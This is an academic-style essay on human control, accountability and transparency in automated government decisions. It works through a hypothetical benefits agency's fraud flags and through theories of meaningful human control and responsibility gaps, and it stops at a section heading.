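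They recognise that this inference needs care. Reversal rates leave out people who were wrongly refused and never appealed, so the rates understate the number of errors and are not directly comparable with an algorithm's results on test data. They suggest a waiting period between the algorithm's prediction and the loss of a benefit, during which people could ask for a hearing. The agency would then learn how often hearings overturn the algorithm's predictions. They also concede that few claimants or lawyers could cross-examine a statistical model, and they recommend that agencies engage neutral experts to examine it.

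Coglianese (2021), in *Administrative Law in the Automated State*, suggests that algorithms might be more faithful agents of democratic institutions than the present system is. Coglianese and Lai, in *Assessing Automated Administration*, add that critics should compare AI with human administration as it is, including the errors and biases of individuals and groups. According to Ferrari Zumbini (2026), in *Automated Administrative Decisions and Due Process*, an Italian law of 2025 already expressly requires public authorities to use AI to become more efficient.

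In 2017, Coglianese and Lehr assumed that algorithms could not write rules from scratch, so humans would have to draw up the options an algorithm would choose from. Language models can now draft those options too. Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, cites reporting that senior officials at the US Department of Transportation plan to have Google's Gemini draft proposed rules "in a matter of minutes or even seconds". An official who approves such a draft after a quick look keeps the legal power to reject it, but she has decided much less of its content than the officials Coglianese and Lehr had in mind.

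### A well-calibrated decision instead of a human one

The legal scholar Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, asks whether people should have a right to a human decision when the state burdens them or allocates a benefit. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) calls his article still the most systematic treatment of the question. Huq tests four justifications: accuracy, the individual's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the need for reasoned and individual treatment, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports a general right.

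His most troubling example is Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. It took one conscientious person to discover the mistake. Huq accepts that human review helped her, but he doubts that a general right to it would help everyone. Review costs money and can introduce new errors. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine’s decision does you wrong* illustrates the danger with school grades. If mostly wealthy parents appeal low grades that their children deserved, and fallible reviewers give in, the number of wrong grades rises.

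Huq is also sceptical that software is harder to understand than people. Nobody can inspect a judge's thoughts, but courts manage by asking questions and requiring evidence. He mentions Flint, Michigan, where community pressure led the city in 2018 to give up a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. The human decisions that replaced it had a far lower hit rate.

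He proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed data and must meet the industry's normal standards of performance. It must also respect due process, privacy and equality. He would not allow machine decisions where there is nothing suitable to measure or where the decision involves a moral judgment. A system might therefore assess how far an applicant can walk, but not whether a dying parent excuses a late tax return.

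Huq based this limit on what prediction software could do in 2020. Language models can now write a reasoned opinion on whether the excuse is good enough. Anyone defending the limit therefore has to argue that a human ought to make the judgment, which is the kind of argument Huq found unconvincing elsewhere.

These proposals do without a human in many individual cases, but they still need all three values, which they apply to the system as a whole instead of to each case. Coglianese and Lehr's proposal needs officials who take responsibility for the system's goals and experts with enough information to test it. Huq wants courts to enforce his right, so a court must be able to question the agency and see how the system performs.

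### Replies from dignity, legitimacy and democracy

The reply based on dignity is that some decisions about people should not be left to calculation, however accurate. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that such decisions involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that relying on measurable facts changes the decision itself. For example, an office that considers only how far an applicant can walk is no longer assessing how her illness affects her life.

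Huq answers that human decisions can be humiliating too. In a busy welfare office, a stranger may judge a claimant's failings in a few minutes and take a dislike to her, so she might prefer an impersonal system. That is probably true of some claimants and offices. But Coglianese, a leading defender of automation, warns in *Law and Empathy in the Automated State* that extreme automation could bring a crisis in human care.

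Dignity may therefore require that applicants can speak to someone who listens. An office could provide this without giving the listener control over the system, or give an official control without letting applicants speak to anyone. Solove and Matsumi observe that people often review algorithmic output badly, so their argument gives little support for having an official only check results at the end.

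The reply based on legitimacy concerns whether people will accept a decision and whether they should. In *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, Conticelli compares how several legal systems would treat two hypothetical cases, a fully automated welfare decision and a partly automated licensing decision. She finds that automation may erode human oversight and the rights to be heard and to receive adequate reasons, and that legal systems that accept AI still converge on keeping such guarantees. Psychological research has linked a fair hearing with greater willingness to obey the law, although Huq notes that later work disputes the evidence. The people of Flint rejected an accurate tool, which shows that accuracy alone does not guarantee public support but does not show that they were right to abandon the tool.

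The reply from democratic answerability is the strongest because it holds even if software performs as well as people. Cofone, in *Public Institutions Can't Outsource Their Reasoning*, argues that agencies and courts must still defend their reasoning when they use AI, although AI sometimes makes this harder. A well-calibrated system could still pursue aims that no elected body chose, as in Loi and Spielkamp's story of the wise chief executive. For citizens to govern themselves, they must be able to ask why the state adopted those aims, and someone in public office must defend them.

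Huq does not accept that a legitimate state must involve each person in its decisions, but democratic answerability does not require this. Loi and Spielkamp accept accountability through auditors, provided that the auditors get their powers from a democratic legislature and answer to the public. Their argument therefore supports accountable institutions but does not settle whether an official must decide every case.

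### Parts, conditions and goods

Some of the disagreement comes from failing to distinguish three claims. A value may be part of control, like an official's power to reject a recommendation. It may be something separate that people need in order to have control, like the time the official needs to read the file. Or it may be a good that control serves, and so a reason for wanting control.

These claims need different support. Whether a value is part of control depends on what "control" means, so better data will not settle it. Whether a value is a condition for control is usually a factual question, which can be answered by finding out whether people lose control without it. If a value is only a good that control serves, control can exist without it, and a government may be able to secure that value by other means.

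Methnani and colleagues write that the three values are "necessary to ensure" control and also that they "constitute" it, treating them as conditions for control in one place and as parts of it in another. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) counts transparency and accountability among the "core elements" of control, but calls accountability the "ultimate aim" of transparency and explainability. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, says that meaningful control preserves responsibility and accountability even when no human is operating the system. This description treats the two values as aims of control, although he also lists them with transparency as three pillars that autonomous systems should adhere to.

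A duty to check and correct a system is best seen as a condition for reliable control, whereas blameworthiness usually follows from control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, however, include someone's acceptance of responsibility in their definition of meaningful control. A critic would have to reject that definition, because no experiment could show that meaningful control, so defined, can exist without such acceptance.

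Accountability is part of the public's control over an office, because citizens cannot direct an institution that never has to answer to anyone on their behalf. It is at most a condition of an official's control over a particular decision, and it probably matters more as time passes and her attention slips. Accountability is also good in itself if Loi and Spielkamp are right about self-government.

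Control requires transparency to the person in charge, and accountability requires transparency to a forum. It is harder to argue that either requires disclosure to the general public. A tax office could share the details of its fraud model with an auditor but not with taxpayers, and still control the model well. Taxpayers could object that the office acts in their name and owes them an explanation, but that objection is about democratic rights, and the office could not answer it by proving that its staff control the model.

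## What the three values require at each level of a decision

When a tax office shows its fraud model to an auditor, it informs one forum about one part of a longer process. Legislators allowed the model, a supplier built it, managers staff the office and officials open the files. They make different choices, so they need different duties and information, and they answer to different forums. Working out what each owes requires dividing the process into parts, and scholars have done this in more than one way.

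### Layers and levels

Verdiesen and colleagues divide control over an automated system into three layers. The technical layer contains the system's inputs, feedback and outputs. In the socio-technical layer people operate the system, and in the governance layer institutions supervise it. The framework was built for autonomous weapons, though its authors suggest trying it in other fields, and it transfers to a benefits office fairly well. Each layer can produce its own accountability gap:

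- Technical gap: nobody can retrieve what the system did, so its operators cannot give a meaningful account. An office would have this gap if its software stored each claimant's score but not the data behind it.
- Socio-technical gap: an expert could interpret the system's behaviour, but the operators lack the skill or knowledge. They may also lack the motivation, if they do not expect anyone to ask.
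- Governance gap: the operators could explain what they did, but no institution presses them to. Junior staff then also lack protection when the fault lies with decisions made above them.

Verdiesen and colleagues split each of the three layers into the periods before, during and after a system's use, which gives nine blocks. A missing block weakens others. In the literature they reviewed, they found no process by which an institution oversees a system while it is running. Because nobody independent was watching, it is hard for a later inquiry to confirm what people did. A benefits office that decides claims every day but is audited once a year has the same problem.

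Scholars of public administration more often divide the subject by scale. In *Introduction to special issue algorithmic transparency in government*, Giest and Grimmelikhuijsen use three levels: macro (national and European rules and institutions), meso (organisations and teams) and micro (the beliefs and behaviour of individual officials). They argue for studying the links between these levels because regulation, office policy and training all affect how an official uses an algorithm.

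Both schemes overlap with the five levels of law and policy, design and purchase, organisation, individual case, and review and redress. Law and policy belongs to the macro level and the governance layer, while the reviewing official works at the micro level, in the socio-technical layer. But the meso level includes the people who buy a system and the managers who set the caseload, and the governance layer includes the legislature that authorises a system and the court that reviews its results. The five levels separate these roles, which makes it easier to see who chose what. But they have no separate level for supervision during use, so someone at the organisation level has to do it.

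### Task responsibility

Sattlegger, Van Den Hoven and Bharosa (2022), in *Designing for Responsibility*, offer a more exact way of saying what people at each level owe. They start from the philosopher Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. A good result that comes about by luck is not enough. The responsible person must make sure that some process will bring the result about, check from time to time that the process still works, and change it if it does not. Sattlegger and colleagues distinguish five duties:

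- Task responsibility: seeing to it that a certain result comes about, such as the correct payment of benefits.
- Negative task responsibility: seeing to it that nobody suffers harm in the process.
- Self-monitoring responsibility: checking one's own process and repairing it.
- Supervisory responsibility: seeing to it that other people act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way.
- Meta-task responsibility: seeing to it that conditions allow people to carry out their tasks without doing harm, and to remain morally responsible for what they do.

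The last duty connects the levels. Sattlegger and colleagues hold that it is fair to make a person responsible only if she can act on moral reasons, has freedom and control, and knows enough to foresee the consequences. An official who sees only a score and has no say over whether to pursue it lacks the freedom, control and knowledge she would need, and the people who designed her screen and her job have failed in their meta-task responsibility.

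These duties are moral, so a job description does not determine them. An official whose job is to carry out an unlawful policy may have a duty not to. Sattlegger and colleagues also believe that only individuals can be morally responsible. Yet when they applied their scheme to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, they had to assign several duties to whole departments, because nobody had designed the system with individual responsibility in mind. An agency has to decide in advance who is to do what if it wants to be able to identify who failed.

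### An agency with 5,000 flags

A hypothetical agency receives 100,000 claims for housing benefit, 2,000 of which contain serious errors that would make the payment too high. Its system flags 5,000 claims, 1,500 of which contain such errors. The system therefore misses 500 claims with serious errors and flags 3,500 correct ones.

Officials have 500 hours to review the flags, which is six minutes a file. They uphold 90% of the flags regardless of merit and suspend 4,500 payments. Only 1,350 of those claims contain a serious error. The other 3,150 people, seven in ten of those suspended, lose their housing money for no good reason.

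The supplier could still truthfully advertise the system as 96% accurate, since it classifies 96,000 of the 100,000 claims correctly. But a system that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate.

Nobody in this agency decided to suspend 3,150 people wrongly. The number results from choices that different people made at different levels.

### Law and policy: the burden of proof

Legislators and ministers allow the system, and they also decide whether the agency may stop a payment before hearing the claimant, and who has to prove what. An official who cannot tell after six minutes whether a claim is correct will suspend the payment if the claimant must prove that it is, but has to keep paying if the agency must prove an error.

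The law can also set the standard of proof. Suppose the agency has to show that an error is more likely than not. A flag alone cannot meet that standard, because only 30% of flagged claims contain a serious error. The agency would need further evidence in every case, and ministers would have to fund the staff to collect it. If ministers impose the standard without funding the staff, they have taken on the task but neglected the meta-task.

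They answer to parliament and voters for the policy, and the government may have to defend the rules in court. To judge the policy, all three need to know its purpose, its legal basis, how many wrongful suspensions the government expected and which alternatives it rejected. This information should be public, because it reveals nothing about individual claimants and little that would help anyone cheat.

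*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) draws on English administrative law to work out what an organisation should record when it commissions a system, builds the model, makes decisions and investigates them. Cobbe and colleagues describe "unwitting opacity", which arises when people do not record organisational choices because they do not realise that anyone will need the records. The minutes of the meeting that approved the system may be more useful to a parliamentary inquiry than the system's code. Cobbe and colleagues do not want offices to record everything, because too much material can overwhelm a forum. They want the information to be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible.

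### Design and purchase: the threshold

The number of flags depends on the threshold, the score above which the system flags a claim. If nobody at the agency changes the supplier's default threshold, the supplier has decided how many people come under suspicion.

How useful six minutes can be also depends on what the flag contains. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates two ways of finding mistakes in SNAP, the US food benefits programme. A risk score ranks claims by their chance of containing an error but does not show where the error is. A language model could point to a specific mismatch, such as wages that differ from the payslip in the file. The simulation assumes that a reviewer with only a risk score needs ten minutes to check one part of a claim and has a 50% chance of finding and correcting the errors there, while a reviewer with a specific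 flag needs five minutes and corrects 80% of the real errors.

Under the main assumptions, review guided by risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as review that combined scores with specific flags. The comparison depends on assumed times and success rates, and Chohlas-Wood notes that whether generative AI can find SNAP errors is largely unproven. Even a perfect reader of documents would miss undeclared income that left no trace in the file. But the basic point that specific flags make review cheaper is sound, because an official can check one payslip in six minutes but cannot reinvestigate a household in that time.

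The right threshold depends on the staff available. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that a threshold chosen only for predictive accuracy is generally not the best when a service has limited capacity. In one of their examples, a service contacts the highest-scoring people in a group of 100, but some ignore the message and others come without being contacted. The service should contact the top 60% if it has room for 40, but only the top 30% if it has room for ten. Chan and colleagues measure success by how many of the right people receive help, so a wrong flag mainly wastes a place. In the benefits agency, a wrong flag can cost someone her rent, which is another reason to set the threshold and the caseload together.

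Purchasing officials are responsible for making sure the agency can inspect and change the threshold. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (2026) recommends that contracts specify what the system must explain, when people can intervene and what powers of control each role has. For example, an official might have the power to reject a flag, and a named director might have the power to change the threshold or switch the system off.

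The supplier answers to the agency under the contract, and the agency answers to auditors for what it bought. The auditors need to know the error rates at several thresholds, who chose the current threshold, and why. Cobbe and colleagues add that the agency should be able to audit its suppliers or compel them to provide information. The reviewing officials need less information, but somebody must tell them that seven in ten flags are wrong, because an official who has heard only that the system is 96% accurate will reasonably assume that most flags are right.

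### Organisation: the caseload

Managers set the six minutes, a realistic figure. In a case study that Chohlas-Wood uses as a benchmark, experienced caseworkers in one US state took less than five minutes a case when they checked only income, and broader checks would have taken about seven and a half minutes. The invented agency's officials therefore have time for a narrow check but not a broad one. The US caseworkers also reviewed cases before any benefit was paid and sent mistakes back to the original caseworker, so a finding led to a corrected amount instead of a suspension.

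Managers can easily miss what is going wrong. *Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) used interviews and observations from 2019 and 2020 to study automated decisions in four areas of Danish administration, including illness benefits and property valuation. Managers were often unaware that they were formally responsible for the decisions and tended to think that the IT unit was. When discussing oversight of fully automated decisions, one head of department asked, "Do you [actually] have to?" The researchers found no official documents that divided responsibility for oversight between units. The software gave managers plenty of figures on case numbers, but they struggled to judge the quality of the decisions.

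In the invented agency, the manager's screen would show 5,000 files closed on time and 90% of flags upheld, which looks like a good system and an efficient team. To find the wrongful suspensions, she would need to have someone fully investigate a random sample of suspended claims. In a sample of 200, about 140 suspensions would be wrongful.

She would also have to repeat the exercise, because the system can go wrong even when nobody in the agency has changed it. Roehl and Crompvoets report that the Danish tax authorities sometimes changed their categories for types of salary without clear warning. Salary data in the system for illness benefits was then missing or faulty, which could lead to wrong decisions. One Danish agency responded to such problems by forming joint teams of lawyers, IT staff and experts on the decision process, each in charge of one part of the system. The agency still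 struggled, but each part had a team responsible for noticing problems.

A named manager should therefore be responsible for the quality of the suspensions as well as their number. She answers to the head of the agency, who answers to auditors and the minister. They need to see the time spent on each file, the share of flags that each team upholds, the results of the samples and any warnings from staff. The public needs to see the totals, including the share of sampled suspensions that were wrong.

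### Individual case: the outcome

The reviewing official chooses the outcome. She can uphold the flag, reject it or, if the rules allow, keep paying while she asks the claimant for a payslip. She owes it to the claimant to check whether the evidence supports the flag. If she cannot do that in six minutes, she ought to tell her manager, who ought to have made it safe to say so. How much freedom the law must leave her is a separate dispute. She answers first to her manager and later, usually through the agency, to an appeal body.

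The claimant and the appeal body both depend on the record of the decision. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, argues that a decision record should let a reader do four things, which apply to a suspension as follows:

- Explain the decision: the record identifies the reason, for instance that the employer reported higher wages than the claimant did.
- Bound it, by seeing what it may and may not be used for. A suspension during a check is not a finding of fraud, and another office should not treat it as one.
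- Re-derive it, or see why that is impossible. This requires the data, the rule and the version of the system that produced the flag.
- Challenge it: the claimant learns where to send her payslip and by when.

Brandes also wants the deciding authority to make the record when it issues the decision, since a reader cannot tell a later account from a rationalisation. The proposal is untested in public offices, but Brandes tried it on made-up records and on 25 statements by online platforms explaining why they had restricted content.

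The same work points out that in any form of record-keeping, a false record can pass every automatic check. If the software adds "reviewed by an official" to each file, the record will be complete even when the official never opened the claim. Cobbe and colleagues therefore insist on recording what happens instead of what the procedure prescribes. In the agency, that would include how long each file was open and which documents the official viewed. But people also adapt to record-keeping. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them.

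### Review and redress: the remedy

An appeal body chooses the remedy, and may restore the payment, order back pay or, if it has the power, make the agency correct the fault for everyone affected. Suppose that 10% of the wrongly suspended claimants appeal and all of them win. The appeal body restores 315 payments, and 2,835 people remain wrongly suspended. The agency can then announce that appeals overturned only 7% of its suspensions, although 70% were wrong.

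More information would help some claimants but would not solve the problem. In *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*, Krafft, Zweig and König describe four ways to secure accountability from the position of the person affected. People can switch to another provider, or someone can test the system's overall results, verify what it is built to optimise, or open up the whole process and make its operators justify it. A benefits claimant cannot switch, and the other three require access and expertise that she does not have. They conclude that the burden can hardly rest on individuals. Some faults are visible only across many cases, so institutions have to check systems on people's behalf.

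In the invented agency, a tribunal that hears one appeal at a time may see each mistaken flag as a separate error. An auditor or ombudsman who sees all 315 successful appeals can ask whether the errors share a cause, and press the agency to reopen the other suspensions. The tribunal is responsible for deciding quickly and giving reasons, and it answers to a higher court. The agency is responsible for passing the results to the people who set the threshold and the caseload. This last step is easily missed. Verdiesen and colleagues found that reviews of Dutch military missions often did not feed into the mandate for the next one, perhaps because different institutions were in charge of reviews and mandates.

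The table sets out what each level of the agency's process requires.

| Level and main choice | Responsibility | Accountability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and policy: burden of proof | Ministers and legislators set a fair burden and fund the staff to meet it | Parliament, voters, courts | The public can see the purpose, legal basis and expected errors |
| Design and purchase: threshold | Purchasing officials keep the threshold under the agency's control; developers report its effects | The agency for the supplier; auditors for the agency | Auditors see error rates at several thresholds; officials learn how often flags are wrong |
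| Organisation: caseload | A named manager provides time and training and samples the results | Head of agency, auditors, minister | Auditors see time per file, samples and staff warnings; the public sees totals |
| Individual case: outcome | The official checks the evidence and reports when she cannot | Manager, appeal body | The claimant gets the reason, its limits and the way to challenge it |
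| Review and redress: remedy | The appeal body corrects the case; the agency corrects the cause | Higher courts, parliament | Claimants get reasons; designers and managers get the pattern of errors |

### A different threshold

If the agency raises the threshold so that the system flags only 2,000 claims, 1,000 of them correctly, officials can spend 15 minutes on each file in the same 500 hours. If they still uphold 90% of flags regardless of merit, they wrongly suspend 900 people instead of 3,150, but they also find only 900 serious errors instead of 1,350.

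The extra time might also improve their judgment. The last two rows of the next table assume that, with 15 minutes, officials recognise 80% of the wrong flags and still uphold 90% of the right ones. This assumption would need to be tested with real officials.

| Arrangement | Staff hours | Serious errors found | People wrongly suspended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 flags, 6 minutes each, 90% upheld | 500 | 1,350 | 3,150 |
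| 2,000 flags, 15 minutes each, 90% upheld | 500 | 900 | 900 |
| 2,000 flags, 15 minutes each, better judgment | 500 | 900 | 200 |
| 5,000 flags, 15 minutes each, better judgment | 1,250 | 1,350 | 700 |

Even without better judgment, five people would avoid a wrongful suspension under the higher threshold for every serious error that the agency no longer finds. Most people would probably accept that exchange, but weighing public money against private hardship is a political choice, so a minister should make it openly. Even at the higher threshold, a flag would not show that an error is more likely than not, because only half of flags would be right.

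### Why one level cannot repair another

Better work at one level often cannot make up for a failure at another. If officials judged every flagged file correctly, they would clear all 3,500 wrong flags but still not see the 500 errors that the system missed. If managers gave them an hour for each file but the screen showed only a score, they would have nothing else to examine in that time. A statute that makes the agency prove each error gives claimants little protection if nobody recorded the grounds for suspension, because a court would have little to compare with the statute.

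Later levels can limit the damage, though often crudely. A court or a minister could order the agency to resume all 4,500 payments. That would help the 3,150 people whose claims were correct, but it would also restart 1,350 payments that are too high, because the agency never worked out which claims were correct. Back pay would also come too late for a family that lost its home while waiting.

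## The view that control means responding to human reasons

In the benefits agency with 5,000 flags, an official looked at every flagged claim before the agency stopped a payment, yet seven in ten of the people who lost their money had claimed correctly. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's theory, control depends on whether the software, staff and rules together respond to the reasons that ought to decide a claim, and on whether somebody understands the whole arrangement and accepts responsibility for it. Having a person look at each case is not enough to create that control, and is not always necessary for it.

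### Guidance control

The theory adapts an account of when people are responsible for their own actions. The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed in 1998 that a person is morally responsible for an action only if she has "guidance control" over it. She does not need a special power to escape the influence of her genes or upbringing. The process in her mind that led to the action has to meet two conditions:

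- Reason-responsiveness: in a wide enough range of circumstances, the process would recognise strong reasons to act differently and lead her to act on them.
- Ownership: she has taken responsibility for the process. She sees, on good evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may react morally to her because of those effects.

A man with severe agoraphobia who knows that he ought to go into the street to help someone, but cannot make himself go, fails the first condition. A brainwashed person may respond intelligently to reasons but fail the second, because someone else installed the process by which he responds. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the result, because she knowingly chose that method.

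Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system much like the coin, as part of the process through which people decide. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into tracking and tracing, and they say a system must meet both to be under meaningful human control.

### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour changes when the relevant human reasons change. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. A thermometer tracks the temperature in this sense, but a stopped clock does not track the time even when it happens to be right.

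On this view, an automated system is under human control only if it tracks both the facts of the case and people's reasons for wanting it to act in a certain way. Good results are not enough. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier that learned to distinguish wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It did well on the pictures it was given, but it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

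Suppose a tax office automatically fines people who file late. Parliament extends the deadline for flooded districts, the office updates the system the same day, and the system stops fining people there. This system meets the condition because its behaviour changes with the law and the facts. A benefits office's fraud model might fail the condition despite fairly accurate scores, perhaps because it has learned that claims sent after midnight often contain errors. An auditor could test this by resubmitting an honest claim and changing only the time. If the score jumps, the model is responding to the hour rather than to anything that bears on entitlement, and a nurse who works night shifts comes under suspicion for no good reason.

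A system that works with probabilities can still be under human control in this sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest setting a reasonable threshold for how reliably a system must respond to reasons, which would be higher for a robot in a hospital than for one in a shop. They do not specify the threshold, so an agency would have to decide how often its system may fail to respond to a good reason. The agency could also make the system respond more reliably by changing the conditions in which it works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a separate lane for self-driving cars that cannot cope with cyclists. A benefits office could similarly keep people with irregular incomes out of an automated process that handles their cases badly.

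### Tracing

The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. She must also understand that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects. Philosophers use "tracing" for cases like that of a drunk driver who was incapable of driving safely when he crashed, but is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. Responsibility for an automated decision can likewise go back to something a person did months earlier.

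The tax office meets this condition if the director who approved the automatic fines has studied the test results, knows that the system makes mistakes when an address is out of date, and accepts that taxpayers may blame her for those mistakes. An agency fails it if different people hold the knowledge and the sense of responsibility. For example, the supplier's engineers may know that their model is unreliable for farmers but assume that officials will catch the errors, while the head of the agency expects to answer for the model but believes it works equally well for everyone. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same split between the programmers of a weapon and the commanders who use it, and conclude that no one in that case satisfies the condition.

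They also doubt that a rule making someone responsible is enough. A commander with too little training may not feel that the system's actions are hers, however strict her legal duty. Tracing is partly meant to prevent harm, which requires someone who is able and motivated to stop it.

### Control without case-by-case review

Some critics of autonomous weapons hold that a human must take a "near-time decision" to start each attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject this as a general requirement, because people can control an outcome through technology and from a distance. The director of the tax office can therefore control fines that no official has seen. A human reviewer may even add no control, since officials who uphold 90% of flags regardless of merit are not responding to the reasons in each file. Software that compared the claim with the payslip would respond to those reasons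 better.

Under this view, an agency can remove its reviewers and still call the system under control only if it can show that the system responds to the right reasons. This requires regular tests, such as changing the hour at which an honest claim was filed and checking that the decision stays the same.

Control does not make a system good, either. In one of their examples, a commander deliberately uses a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war, because she wants the military advantage of an unlawful attack. They hold her culpable because the weapon is under her control. A minister could have the same kind of control over software that drives people off benefits. Whether that counts as meaningful human control of a public system depends on whose reasons the system is supposed to track.

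### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to operators, designers, legislators or others, depending on the context. In the benefits agency, the legislature wants people who cannot afford their rent to keep their homes, while the agency wants to cut overpayments by a fifth this year. The official wants to finish today's files but is troubled by one of them. The claimant wants someone to notice that her employer reported the same wages twice.

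Veluwenkamp (2022) describes a scale by Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio that sorts these reasons by their distance from the action, from proximal to distal. Proximal reasons are simple and close in time to the action, such as a driver's intention to steer right. Distal reasons are more general and remote, such as her plan to get home safely. A car can respond perfectly to the steering wheel and still not get her home safely. In the agency, a payment stops as soon as an official clicks "suspend", so the system tracks the official's proximal intention. But when the suspension takes rent money from a family entitled to it, the system does not track the legislature's distal reason.

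A more distal reason does not always have authority over a less distal one. The statute should prevail when it conflicts with an official's wish to finish her cases quickly. But the agency's savings target is also more distal than the official's worry that a claimant missed a deadline because of a hospital stay, and the law may well give more weight to the worry.

In government, authority comes from law, which suggests a different order of priority. A public system should first track the reasons that the legislature has made relevant. The agency's targets count only within those limits, and the official's judgment counts where the law leaves discretion. The claimant's reasons count wherever the law makes her circumstances relevant, but the system can respond to them only if she has a way to submit them.

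Veluwenkamp distinguishes motivating reasons, which people act on, from normative reasons, which are facts that count in favour of acting. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason but not a normative one. He argues that systems must track normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility behind the tracking condition depend on them. An addict is strongly motivated to take a drug, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping.

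For a public office, this means that a system does not track the right thing merely by carrying out what officials believe or want. If an official wrongly thinks that a claimant is lying, she has a motivating reason to stop the payment, but the facts do not support stopping it. A minister who wants fewer claimants regardless of the statute also has a motivating reason without that support. Veluwenkamp's reading is hard to reconcile with Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's verdict on the unlawful attack, since they accept that the weapon tracks the commander's wrong reasons. But Veluwenkamp's reading suits government better, because otherwise an agency could bring an unlawful system under meaningful human control simply by wanting what the system does.

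A drawback of this reading is that people disagree about what the normative reasons are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that two people may agree on the tracking condition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. Courts and legislatures can settle some of these disagreements for a public body, though a law may be unjust.

Veluwenkamp also sees a problem for assigning responsibility. On some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, every reason is a reason for everyone. If a family's need for its rent money is equally a reason for the minister, the supplier and the official, then knowing that a system should have tracked that need does not show which of them is responsible when the system fails to do so. He prefers to let tracing alone determine responsibility.

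Baum, Kiener, Langer and Laux reply in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that a person's reasons can come from their role. For example, a professor has a duty to make time for her students because she is their supervisor, whatever reasons other people have. This fits public offices well, because statutes assign duties to particular posts. But such a duty is of little use if the person in the post does not know what the system does, so the tracing condition is still needed.

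### Four properties for designers

This account alone may not tell a purchasing official what to ask a supplier. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2022), in *Meaningful human control*, try to make it usable by deriving four properties from it. They apply these properties to self-driving cars and to an imagined hiring system that scores recorded job interviews by facial expression, word choice and tone of voice. The system has learned from interviews with current staff and their performance reviews. It rejects candidates who score below a threshold that the employer sets, and gives neither the candidates nor the employer an explanation.

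- A moral operating domain: people define the situations in which the system can work and those in which it ought to, and the system stays within them. An employer would have to consider candidates' wish to decide how they present themselves, as well as its own wish to save time.
- Compatible representations: people and software work with matching pictures of the task and of each other's limits. They do not if the software rates a lively face as "creative" and the employer means something else.
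- Ability and authority that match responsibility: nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who may overrule the scores but only signs the list has authority on paper without the ability to use it.
- Links to people who know their responsibility: anyone who takes a morally important decision about the system knows at the time that it is one, and investigators can later find the decisions that led to any outcome.

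The third property is probably the easiest for a public office to check. The office can ask whether each person it names as responsible is allowed to change the outcome and has the time and information to do so. An official who is given six minutes and only a score does not have enough of either.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues consider all four properties necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. They leave open how much of each is enough and do not test them on a working system. They also expect the moral boundaries to remain blurred, so people must judge when a system may operate outside them and whether anyone should use it at all. The properties can therefore give an auditor good questions to ask about a system, but not a standard for deciding whether it passes.

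### The responsibility gap

When a system fails the tracing condition, its mistakes may leave a responsibility gap. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) began the debate with an argument about machines that learn. Normally the manufacturer specifies what a machine will do, and an operator who uses it as specified takes over control of it, and therefore responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.

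A machine that keeps learning during use does not fit this division. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift in an office tower that leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a costly meeting. The lift had changed its settings to suit the traffic in the building, and the manufacturer could not have predicted the result. A system that learns by trial and error will also inevitably make some errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or accept that traditional ideas of responsibility will not cover everything they do.

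Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that this is too narrow. A bureaucracy can produce responsibility gaps without any learning machine, because so many people contribute to what it does. Responsibility also takes several forms, and any of them can be missing. The table applies their four types of gap to a benefits office.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
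|---|---|---|
| Culpability | A person who deserves blame | The supplier's data, the threshold and the caseload together cause avoidable wrongful suspensions that no individual could have foreseen |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their reasons to one another | An official cannot tell a claimant why she suspended the payment, because she does not know what the score means |
| Public accountability | An explanation from public officials to a public forum | A private company's analysts chose the threshold, and parliament cannot examine their work |
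| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm and can act on it | Engineers and managers think only about speed and cost |

Active responsibility is close to what other writers call forward-looking responsibility. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think a gap in culpability matters partly because people who can always excuse themselves have less incentive to take care. Victims may also find it harder to get compensation.

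### Are the gaps real?

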